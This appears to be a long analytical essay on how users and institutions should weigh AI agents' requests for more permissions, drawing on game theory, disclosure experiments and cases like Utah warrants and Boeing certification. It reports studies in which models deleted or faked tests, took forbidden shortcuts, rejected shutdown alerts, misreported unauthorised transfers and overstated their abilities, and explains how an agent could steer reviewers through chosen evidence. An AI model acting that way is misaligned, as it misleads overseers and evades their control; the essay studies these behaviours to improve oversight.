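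It is unclear how much of this applies to permissions. Changing someone's political views takes a conversation, but a user facing a permission prompt usually wants the work to continue and needs little persuading. The loss of accuracy is probably the more relevant result. If developers trained an agent on how often users accept its requests, they would reward whatever wording gets approved, and an unproven promise gets approved more often than a specific purpose does. Nothing in the Codex instructions suggests this kind of training. Which facts a model includes in a request is a separate problem from how it words them.

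### Anthropic's prompt to switch to auto mode

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Users who had already chosen a different default might see a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. By agreeing, a user would let auto mode handle a whole class of permission requests until they changed back.

Anthropic's announcement describes this prompt but doesn't quote it, so readers can't use the announcement to annotate its wording as in the example above. The prompt's timing and frequency look good by the standards of the research. It appears once, rather than among dozens of similar prompts, and concerns one setting.

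People who had never chosen a default received a notice instead of the question, and their new sessions started in auto mode. Research on defaults suggests that most of them will probably stay there, partly because people read a maker's default as a recommendation. Anthropic was more cautious with customers on its Enterprise plan. It left auto mode off for them at first, unless an administrator turned it on, so that they had time to review the change.

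The effect of switching to auto mode also depends on the user's current permission settings. If a user approves each command by hand, switching lets many commands run without a human seeing them first. If a user has a rule that allows any Python command, switching adds checking, because auto mode sets such broad rules aside and sends those commands to the classifier. It also adds checking for users who normally skip permission prompts altogether, as happens in a quarter of interactive sessions. A single wording of the prompt is therefore unlikely to be neutral for all these users.

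Besides the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic cites two comparisons in its case for switching to auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Business users of auto mode also produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Users chose their own modes in both comparisons, so differences between the users and their projects may explain some of the results.

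A user looking at the prompt can't check these specific claims, because they can't rerun Anthropic's studies. In the announcement, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Users can apply this advice because they know whether the next job touches a live system.

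## What a request from an interested party can reveal

When an agent proposes a standing rule, it implies that it is ready for more authority. If it would make the same proposal whether or not it was ready, the proposal gives the user no evidence of its readiness. Patients face the same problem when a surgeon recommends surgery, as do voters when a school board asks for a bigger budget. Economists have worked out what a sensible listener can still learn from an interested party, and psychologists have tested how well real listeners do.

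### A claim that costs nothing

Suppose 30% of the systems that might ask for some level of authority are fit for it, and the reviewer can't tell which. If only the fit ones say "I am ready for more authority", the claim shows that a system is fit. If all the fit ones and half of the unfit ones say it, the claim raises the chance that a system is fit from 30% to about 46%. If they all say it, the chance stays at 30%. A confident or eloquent claim is no stronger evidence unless fit systems are more confident or eloquent than unfit ones.

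Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proves that when a well-informed sender and a receiver want similar but not identical things, the sender will reveal only a rough range in which the truth lies.

For example, suppose a system's fitness is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10. The reviewer wants to grant exactly as much authority as the system is fit for, while the system has accurate information about its own fitness and always aims for 1 more than that. If the reviewer believed exact numbers, a system at 5 would report 6. The reviewer would learn to subtract 1, the system would learn to add another 1, and soon the reviewer could learn nothing about the system's fitness from exact numbers.

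In this example, at most two vague messages can be credible, "below 3" and "above 3". The reviewer responds with the middle of the range each message describes, which is 1.5 for the first and 6.5 for the second. A system at 2 would like a level of 3, and 1.5 is closer to 3 than 6.5 is, so the system has no reason to lie. If the system wanted only 0.1 more than it was fit for, up to seven messages could be credible, but if it wanted 2.5 more, no message would carry any information.

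A yes-or-no approval leaves even less room for a request to be informative. A system that prefers a yes whatever the facts will use whichever wording is approved most often, whether or not it is fit for the authority. According to a game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but if their interests are directly opposed, both end up as they would if the messages were noise.

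An admission against the system's interest is still informative. If a system says "I am not ready for this", a reviewer can usually believe it, because a system that always wanted more authority would never say so.

A request also shows that something is blocking the work, but the system may not need what it asks for. According to Trębacz and colleagues, when OpenAI's Auto-review refused to let Codex act outside its sandbox, Codex found an acceptable solution without the refused action in more than half of cases.

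### When the system chooses the evidence

The natural response to cheap talk is to ask for evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold evidence but can't fake it, and treats the two as opposite extremes, with most real situations in between. If faking is impossible, a reviewer who knows what evidence exists can learn from what is missing. For example, if an agent shows the logs of only nine of its last ten jobs, the tenth log would probably hurt its case.

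An interested party may also get to decide what evidence is produced. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to conduct and must then report the full result to a judge. The paper's numerical example applies equally to a system that chooses its own test.

Suppose 30 of 100 systems are fit for more authority. The reviewer approves any system that is at least 50% likely to be fit, which is reasonable if wrongly approving and wrongly refusing are equally bad. With no evidence, each system has a 30% chance of being fit, so the reviewer refuses them all. With a perfect test, the reviewer approves only the 30 fit systems.

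The best test from the system's point of view always passes fit systems and passes unfit ones with probability 3/7. All 30 fit systems pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unfit ones. The reviewer sees a pass, works out that the chance of fitness is exactly 50%, and approves. The approval rate is now 60%, and half of the approved systems are unfit.

The reviewer gains nothing from the test, even though they make no mistake in following it. They know how it works and that the system picked it to get as many approvals as possible, and approving a system that passes is still as good as refusing it. If they follow the test, they are right about 30 of the 60 systems they approve and all 40 they refuse, or 70 in total. They would also have been right about 70 by refusing every system, since 70 are unfit.

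A stricter reviewer would get a better test. If the reviewer approved only systems that were at least 75% likely to be fit, the system would have to choose a test that passed only 10 of the unfit systems. The reviewer would then approve 40 systems and be right about 90 of the 100. This works only if the system believes the reviewer will stick to 75%, and a reviewer who thinks 50% is enough will be tempted to approve a system that is 60% likely to be fit.

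The example assumes that both sides start from the same 30%, that the reviewer has no other evidence, and that an exact 50% counts as a yes. More importantly, it assumes that the reviewer knows how the test was designed and that the system reports the result honestly. If the reviewer wrongly took every pass as proof of fitness, the system could choose a test that everyone passes. If the system could secretly take the 3/7 test twice and report the better result, about 77 of the 100 would pass, and 61% of those would be unfit.

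Coding agents sometimes have this kind of power over the evidence. An agent may write the tests for its own code or choose which past jobs to mention, much as a bank's trading unit might change the measure of its own risk. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) describe an experiment in which GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to configure a server and then deleted the script that tested it. GPT-5 mini couldn't build a database program, so it read the test file and wrote a fake program that printed the expected answers. Neither model was asking for more authority, but a reviewer who relied on those test results would have been worse off than Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who gets an honest report.

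### When the system chooses the proposal

A reviewer who knows all the facts can still get a bad outcome if someone else decides what they vote on. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, studied local referendums on public spending. A school superintendent proposes a budget, and if the voters reject it, spending goes back to a level fixed by law. The voters can't propose their own budget.

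Suppose that a system's authority is at level 1 and the human's ideal is level 4. The human dislikes missing the ideal equally in either direction, so levels 1 and 7, each three levels away, are equally bad. The system tries to get as much authority as it can and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 7. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, so the human accepts. Without that assumption, the system could offer 6.9, which is strictly better for the human than staying at 1.

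If the human can amend the offer, the system's advantage disappears. Whatever the system proposes, the human changes it to 4, and 4 takes effect.

Measuring the catch rate would not reveal this problem, because even a well-informed reviewer would accept 6.9 if the only alternative was 1. The human could therefore approve every request correctly and still give the system far more authority than they wanted.

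The worse the current situation is for the human, the more authority the system can get. From level 0, the human would accept level 8, but from level 3 they would accept no more than level 5. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, because the officials then can't threaten them with no service at all. Likewise, a user who lets an agent run harmless commands from the start has less reason to accept a sweeping rule later.

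In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer can't change what happens if voters reject the proposal. A coding agent can partly change what happens if the user refuses its request, because the actions it attempts determine how often the user gets interrupted. A user who faces a prompt every minute may prefer almost any rule to the status quo, which is roughly why some Codex users switched to Full Access. The agent can cause this without intending to. Romer and Rosenthal's typical proposer is an "interested professional" who may sincerely believe that the community needs more of the service.

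Some products let users amend a request. Codex users, for example, can grant only some of the permissions it requests. In Claude Code, a user who wants the `npm test` rule without the asterisk has to write it in the permissions menu. But the ability to amend a request only helps users who understand what the requested rule covers and know what they want instead.

### Human advisers with something to gain

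The listeners in these models work out exactly how much to discount what they hear. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that real people don't, and that telling people about an adviser's conflict of interest can leave them worse off.

Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment. The 147 students played either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of coins in a jar, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely and then suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator guessed too high. In some of the second group's sessions, the estimator saw a note in large type under the advice explaining how the adviser was paid.

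| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by about $4 more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The estimators' errors grew and their earnings fell, although the fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

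The jars held $18.16 on average and students tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose the conflict in their own handwriting suggested $255,000. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency*, their review of this research, that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

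They give two reasons why disclosure might make advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel that misleading someone is fairer after a warning. In one follow-up study, people judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found a different problem with disclosure. Participants chose between two die rolls, one of which offered prizes worth more than twice as much as the other's. Some advisers would get a prize only if the participant chose the worse roll. When these advisers steered participants towards the worse roll, 52% took it if they didn't know about the conflict of interest and 81% took it if they did. Participants trusted the advice less after the disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt.

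That pressure fell when participants could decide in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict of interest from someone other than the adviser. A second, unbiased adviser also helped, but only when participants received both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that that adviser's advice was biased.

Other experiments have produced results more favorable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that such results often come from experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Disclosure is less useful where the bias is unintentional, as they think it often is in medicine. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect and suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary if advisers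 compete for clients.

None of these experiments involved an AI adviser, so some of the effects may not carry over. Few users worry about insulting Codex, so the embarrassment that made people take the worse die roll should be weaker. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested number, is more likely to apply. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that the figure came from someone who wanted a high or low answer had no significant effect. Similarly, a user could settle on a rule close in scope to the one an agent drafted, even if they know that the agent tends to ask for too much.

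### Whether AI systems want more authority

So far we have assumed that the system prefers more authority to less. Researchers have begun to test whether AI models behave as if they have this preference, mostly by looking for attempts to take authority rather than requests for it.

Azarm and colleagues gave seven models a total of 2,800 tasks as administrators of a Linux computer. An AI judge looked for power-seeking, which included acquiring resources, evading oversight and resisting shutdown beyond what the task required. After a correction for the judge's errors, the models did this in between 0% and 5.6% of tasks. The judge separately scored unnecessary increases in a model's own autonomy, such as giving itself passwordless administrator access. These occurred in an average of 0.27% of tasks before the correction, and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. The true figure could be higher, because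 the judge didn't count unneeded use of administrator rights if it was standard practice.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of power-seeking, but much of it looks like confusion. The model could see a list of upcoming tasks, treated this as permission to start on them, and guessed from their names what to do. It exceeded its authority but showed no sign of trying to gain more.

The models more often resisted instructions to stop. Partway through some runs, the model received an alert with an agreed security code, instructing it to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%. Both cited doubts that the message was genuine. Claude, for example, took it for a trick because it had arrived as a user message. That could be reasonable caution, but a system that decides which orders to stop are valid has taken over part of the reviewer's job.

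*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether models take shortcuts such as moving money from another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. Ten models did so in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

The models seem to have taken the shortcuts because they wanted to finish the task. When the official route was open and the shortcut was forbidden, they took the shortcut in about 2% of runs. When the official route could not work, this rose to almost 18%. Telling them that the stakes were critical made no difference. When the shortcut was allowed, they took it in about 8% of runs if it was useful and almost never if it was useless. A model that wanted money or control for its own sake would have had no reason to pass up a shortcut that was allowed, even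 if it was useless for the task.

Some models also gave misleading accounts of what they had done. For example, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't consider this proof of deliberate deception, but such an account would mislead a reviewer whether or not it was deliberate.

Other evidence is less reassuring. *PropensityBench* (2025) puts models under several kinds of pressure, including the prospect of more formal authority, ranging from control of under 5% of an organisation to 99.9%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues summarise its results as showing that models often use dangerous tools under pressure. But its scenarios are simulated and high-stakes, so models may behave differently in ordinary work.

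A model might also learn to seek approval for its own sake. It is hard to tell whether a model writes good code to serve its user or to score well with whatever grades its training, because both aims usually produce the same code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates the two aims by training a model on invented documents, from which it learns that its grader prefers one thing and its user another. Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions more often did what the grader preferred. If approved requests earned reward in training, a model like this might learn to write whatever got approved.

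Models sometimes take less latitude than they could. In one of the blocked-route tests, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team to cover a shortfall, while GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. Anthropic reports that on complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. These findings are evidence against a general drive for more latitude, though a model that asks many questions about a task may still propose broad rules.

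### Whether they overstate what they can do

A model's claim that it is ready for more authority is a prediction about its future work, and models regularly overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

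| Model | Estimated success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models' overestimates were nearly as high for solutions that failed as for those that worked, so a reviewer could not correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. Given one solution that worked and one that failed, GPT-5.2-Codex would rate the working one higher about 58% of the time and Gemini 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models came close to making the same claims regardless of the facts, even though nothing in the experiment rewarded exaggeration.

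*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gives an example from October in which the small model Qwen3.5-9B and the much stronger GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success before attempting a task. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. A reviewer with only these estimates could not have told which model was more likely to succeed.

Stronger models may estimate their own success rates more accurately. On two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested three families of models on 1,140 short programming tasks and found all of them overconfident. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

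Models can also be too pessimistic. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to assess attempts that were three quarters complete, it gave them a 17% chance of success on average, but 27% succeeded. Its confidence fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed, so its doubts were hardly more useful than its earlier optimism. When a model is a poor judge of its own work, its admissions of weakness are therefore less informative than they are in theory.

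How the reviewer asks makes some difference. Kaddour and colleagues also told the second copy to look for bugs before estimating, which reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more for failed solutions than for good ones, although the samples were too small to be sure. GPT's estimates fell equally for both, so they were no better at distinguishing good solutions from failed ones.

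Being good at one job also doesn't show that a model is ready for the next. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill were relatively unreliable, and that performance varied widely even between tasks that used the same data. A request for authority over a class of actions should therefore come with evidence of how well the agent performs those actions, not of its general ability.

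### Bias without a wish for authority

A system can ask for too much authority without wanting it. If developers reward finished work and don't penalise unnecessary permissions, a model that asks for slightly too much will finish slightly more often and earn more reward. Over many training rounds, this could produce a model that consistently asks for too much, just as a model that valued authority would.

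Whether a system requests more authority because of its training or because it seeks control doesn't much change how far a reviewer should trust the request. Sobel and Crawford's analysis requires only that the sender's messages favour more authority than the receiver would choose. The cause matters more for the remedy. A developer can reduce a bias that comes from training by changing what training rewards, and even a simple change to the task helped in a small follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. Two Gemini models had taken forbidden shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked, but took them in only 4 of 18 when they also had an approved way to report the problem. A reporting channel would probably not satisfy a system that truly sought control.

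The company that makes the agent also has interests. It may earn more if people use the agent more, and an agent that interrupts less is easier to sell. Feng and colleagues note that companies often promote autonomy as a major advance. The company also trains the model, writes the approval dialog, chooses the default answer and often publishes the evidence that the agent is safe, so it may influence a request more than the model does.

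The maker's interests partly align with the user's, because an agent that deletes a customer's database is bad for business. But the maker gains whenever a user grants more authority, while much of the harm from a mistake falls on the user. The maker is therefore an adviser with a moderate conflict of interest, and its staff may sincerely believe that most users would be better off with fewer prompts.

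Disclosing that conflict on each prompt would probably do little, because users would still have to work out how much it had affected the request. It would help more if someone else chose the evidence. Feng and colleagues propose that a third party certify how autonomously an agent behaves. The certifier would need to be independent of the maker in practice, because a maker that could choose among several certifiers would again be choosing its own test.

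## How organisations grant authority to those who ask for it

Organisations were handling requests for authority long before AI agents existed. A police officer who wants to search a house has to ask a judge. An aircraft maker needs its regulator's permission to certify its own planes, a trading desk needs its managers' permission to take more risk, and a junior doctor needs a senior doctor's agreement to treat patients alone. Whoever makes the request often knows more about the case than whoever decides it, and usually wants it approved.

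| Case | Who asks | Who grants | Who supplies the evidence | How the authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrants in Utah | A police officer | The judge on call | The officer, in a sworn statement | The officer carries out the search, or the warrant lapses |
| Certificates for new Boeing aircraft | Boeing | The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Boeing and, in 2025 and 2026, FAA inspectors working in alternate weeks | The FAA withdraws it, or its term runs out |
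| Risk limits at JPMorgan | A trading unit | Senior managers and risk staff | The unit, which designed a new measure of its own risk | Managers order the unit to stop trading |
| Unsupervised work by trainee doctors | The trainee, unless the supervisor offers first | Supervisors | Supervisors who have watched the trainee work | A supervisor steps back in |

A warrant is close to a one-off approval because it covers a single search. The other three cases involve standing authority, so they are more like the rules a coding agent proposes.

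### Search warrants in Utah

An American judge should approve a search warrant only if there is probable cause, roughly a good reason to think the search will turn up evidence of a crime. An officer in Utah applies online by choosing a template and filling in the facts of the case, the place to search and a summary of the officer's own qualifications, which users call the "hero statement". The system alerts the judge on call, who approves or denies the application. The suspect doesn't know about the application, so nobody argues against it.

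The system also records when the judge opens and decides each application. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used these times to study over 33,000 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% at first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. That time covers reading the application, deciding, and issuing the warrant.

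The length of the applications gives some evidence of whether the judges were checking them, which approval rates can't show. The median approved application had 979 words, which an average adult would need about four minutes to read, and the median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds. Judges may well read faster than average, but even at 650 words a minute, which is closer to scanning than reading, many approvals came too quickly for the judge to have finished the application.

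Longer warrant applications also took hardly any longer to approve. The correlation between length and review time was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says this suggests that judges "are only doing a perfunctory reading".

Judges and lawyers who saw the early results offered several innocent explanations, and de Figueiredo and colleagues tested them:

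- Requests to take a suspected drunk driver's blood are nearly all alike, and judges do approve them faster. Leaving them out raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds.
- Judges may skip standard wording and read only the facts. The median application had 465 words of facts, but their length predicted review time no better than the length of the whole application did.
- Some applications are almost copies of others. Without them, the median approval time went down slightly instead of up.
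- Judges may quickly approve an application that they have already seen and sent back. Counting only first submissions added three seconds.

Judges did spend somewhat longer reviewing longer documents. After allowing for the type of crime, the district, the time of day and the judge's background, an extra 600 words was associated with about an extra minute of review. However, 600 words a minute is still about the speed at which people scan a page for particular words.

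One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. The application contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it. Another judge took 39 seconds over a request to search a phone. The officer had put the phone's description where the place or person should have been, and the judge issued the warrant with the same wording. It allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector, but did not identify the phone's owner.

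### Whether the weak requests had already gone

The rival explanation for the approval rate is that weak warrant applications rarely reach a judge. Officers want warrants that judges will approve and that will survive a challenge at trial, so they learn what judges expect. In some districts, prosecutors commonly check the draft first. Former FCC commissioners described similar filtering between the agency and its adviser.

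de Figueiredo and colleagues accept that this may explain much of the approval rate. When they read 231 approved applications chosen at random, they found several with little or no basis for probable cause, but most looked justified. For illustration, suppose that 3% of first-time approvals were unsound. Out of 1,000 applications, judges would deny 70 and wrongly approve about 28. If every denial was correct, they would have caught 70 out of 98 unsound applications, or about 71%. That is a much better catch rate than Anthropic's testers managed with dangerous commands, despite the three-minute reviews.

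This estimate counts only faults that a reader can see. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her home during a raid that a judge had approved. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, the judge reportedly signed five no-knock warrants within twelve minutes, and later investigations showed that officers had lied under oath in applying for the warrant. A slower reader might have noticed how little evidence the application offered for entering without knocking. But the judge could not have detected a plausible lie by reading the application more carefully, and had no other source of information.

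Good applications alone also don't easily explain the differences between Utah's judges. Within a single district, some judges approved nearly everything and others less than 80%. In the most extreme district, the slowest judges typically took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Judges with law degrees were less likely to approve an application, and so were former prosecutors, perhaps because they had seen how warrants fail in court. Judges also spent about 13 seconds less on a review for each year they had served, a pattern that either skill or habit would produce.

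Several officers told the researchers that they knew which judges to avoid and often held back an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. If so, the lenient judges probably receive more than their share of weak applications, which makes their near-perfect approval rates more worrying. But the strict judges may not be better reviewers, since some of their refusals could be mistakes.

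De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that the judges are not simply rubber-stamping applications, because they refuse some, and some judges refuse more than others. Their confirmation probably stops the most egregious applications but is nearly a formality for those with subtler problems.

Denials took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals, partly because a judge has to give a reason for a denial. But the judges also resemble Manzey's students, who slowed down when they noticed that a reading didn't fit. De Figueiredo and colleagues think that judges expect to approve and do so quickly if everything looks normal. If judges checked strictly, denials would be faster than approvals, because a judge could deny an application as soon as one requirement was missing but would have to check every requirement to approve it.

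Judges on warrant duty, which they call "Signing Week", also handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, some of them late at night, so it would be unfair to blame all of this on laziness. The problem is also older than the website. Richard Van Duizend and colleagues observed 84 warrant proceedings for a study published in 1985 and found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

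For the same reason, forcing judges to spend longer may not help. A compulsory timer would make officers wait, but a judge could spend the extra minutes on something else. De Figueiredo and colleagues prefer random audits, in which a second judge reviews an hour of a colleague's decisions. They also suggest showing judges how often the searches they approved found anything.

A warrant's authority ends with the search, so a bad approval doesn't keep permitting new searches for months. The search itself is hard to undo, though. A suspect can challenge the warrant in court afterwards, but by then the police have entered the home or read the messages.

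Judges' mistakes in Utah are hard to study because the courts keep approved applications, but the state apparently deletes denied ones within weeks or months. A coding agent's settings file has a similar gap if it lists the rules a user accepted but not the ones they rejected.

### Boeing and the right to certify its own aircraft

The FAA has too few inspectors to do all of its certification work, so it lets some companies do part of it. At Boeing, a group that represents the FAA certifies the company's aircraft. The FAA calls the group independent, but its members are Boeing employees.

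The group has done design certification, which establishes that a new model meets the safety rules, and has issued airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to operate. These two kinds of work have very different histories.

The FAA delegated much of the design work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers said they hadn't known.

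A regulator that delegates work still has to choose which parts to check itself, and it chooses those that look new or risky. If most of its information comes from the company, the company's account influences both the answer and what the regulator thinks to ask. This can go wrong without anyone lying, simply because people at the company consider a change minor and don't mention it.

In 2019, after the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for that model. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. FAA inspectors issued the certificates themselves until the FAA (2025) announced that it would return some of this authority to Boeing. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft of both models in alternating weeks.

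On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that it would return full authority to issue airworthiness certificates to Boeing from the following Monday. Over eight months, it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. Boeing had lacked full authority over the 737 MAX's certificates for about seven years.

### Why alternating weeks make a better test

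Suppose Boeing had recorded its own inspections and reported two serious faults for every 100 aircraft. That figure could mean that Boeing builds good aircraft, or that its inspectors miss faults. Nobody could tell which, because the same people would be looking for the faults and reporting them.

Now suppose FAA inspectors take over from Boeing's every other week on the same production line. If they find six faults per 100 aircraft and Boeing's inspectors still find two, Boeing's inspectors are probably missing about two thirds of what the FAA would catch. If both find about two, Boeing's inspectors are probably about as good as the FAA's. The regulator can conclude this without knowing the true number of faults, which the warrant researchers lacked.

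Alternating weeks also keep Boeing, the applicant, from choosing its best cases, because its record covers whatever aircraft come up in its weeks. The factory, the models and the season are much the same in both sets of weeks, so if the aircraft improve during the trial, both sets of results improve.

The design still has weaknesses. Everyone at the factory knows which side is certifying aircraft that week, so a company could hold a doubtful aircraft back for a few days, and its inspectors have good reason to be more careful than usual during a trial. The comparison is also poor at detecting rare faults. If one aircraft in 500 had a dangerous defect and each side certified 150, there would be a 55% chance that neither side saw one. The FAA's announcements give no figures for the findings, so outsiders can't tell how close the two sides' results were or how large a difference the trial could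 have detected.

A more basic problem is that the organisation asking for authority and the one granting it may both miss the same fault. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing before Boeing delivered the aircraft. The FAA was issuing all of the model's airworthiness certificates at the time, so its final check had not caught the fault. If Boeing's check would also have missed it, a trial of the two checks would have rated them as comparable.

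That accident also supports one of the FAA's reasons for handing the job back. Once workers close a panel, an inspector at the end of the line can't easily see what is behind it. The FAA said in 2025 that sharing the certificates would free inspectors to watch critical assembly stages, look for trends, and check whether employees could report safety problems without fear of retaliation. Giving up the final signature may therefore improve oversight if the inspectors do move to the factory floor.

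The FAA has said it will continue its inspections and audits. Boeing's wider permission to act for the agency also expires unless the FAA renews it, and the current three-year term began in June 2025. It is too early to say whether the FAA was right to restore the certificates. The alternating weeks did not test design certification, where the earlier delegation failed badly, and good results on finished aircraft are little evidence of how Boeing would assess a new control system.

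### JPMorgan's new measure of risk

In early 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, was building very large positions in credit derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The bank limited the office's risk partly by capping its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most it could lose in a day, excluding the worst one day in twenty.

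The office exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row that January, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a case study of the bank's risk limits. It could have asked for a higher limit, reduced its positions or changed how it measured them. A US Senate subcommittee investigation published in March 2013 found that the bank raised a limit and changed the measure.

The bank's chief executive and chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the VaR limit for the whole bank. According to the request, the office had developed a better model, due by the end of the month, that would greatly reduce its measured risk. An analyst in the office had designed the model, and the bank's separate model review group approved it. When the office began using it, its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which brought the office back within its limit without it having sold anything.

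Some of the improvement came from an arithmetic error. The bank's own inquiry found that a spreadsheet divided the change between two rates by their sum, when the designer had meant to use their average, which halved the result. The reviewers had known that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and they approved it on the understanding that the office would automate the process. The bank later found the problems and went back to the old model.

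The office may have sincerely believed that the old model exaggerated its risk. Banks revise their models regularly, and people outside the office reviewed and passed this one. But a unit that is over its limit has far more reason to look for faults that overstate its risk than for faults that understate it. The managers relied on a measure that contained an error nobody had noticed.

Other measures showed that something was wrong. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. The case study reports that traders and their managers disregarded several of these limits. Meanwhile, the face value of the portfolio's contracts roughly tripled.

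On 23 March, the head of the office learned that the day before, the portfolio had broken another limit, this one on how much it could lose if the market came to see companies as less creditworthy. This time she ordered trading to stop immediately. That kept the portfolio from growing, but the bank still held what it had already bought. The bank first put its losses for the year to the end of March at about $0.7 billion, then later added about $0.7 billion because the traders had valued their positions too generously. By the end of the year, the losses had reached about $6.2 billion, so most came after managers had withdrawn the authority to trade.

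### Trainee doctors

Hospitals have to decide when each trainee is ready to do each task without supervision, which medical educators call an entrustment decision. In a widely used scheme that the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate began to set out in 2005, a training programme divides medical work into units, such as admitting a patient to hospital. For each unit, a trainee has one of five levels of authority: only watching, acting with a supervisor in the room, acting with a supervisor nearby, acting alone, or supervising others. A trainee can therefore work alone on one task and need close supervision on another.

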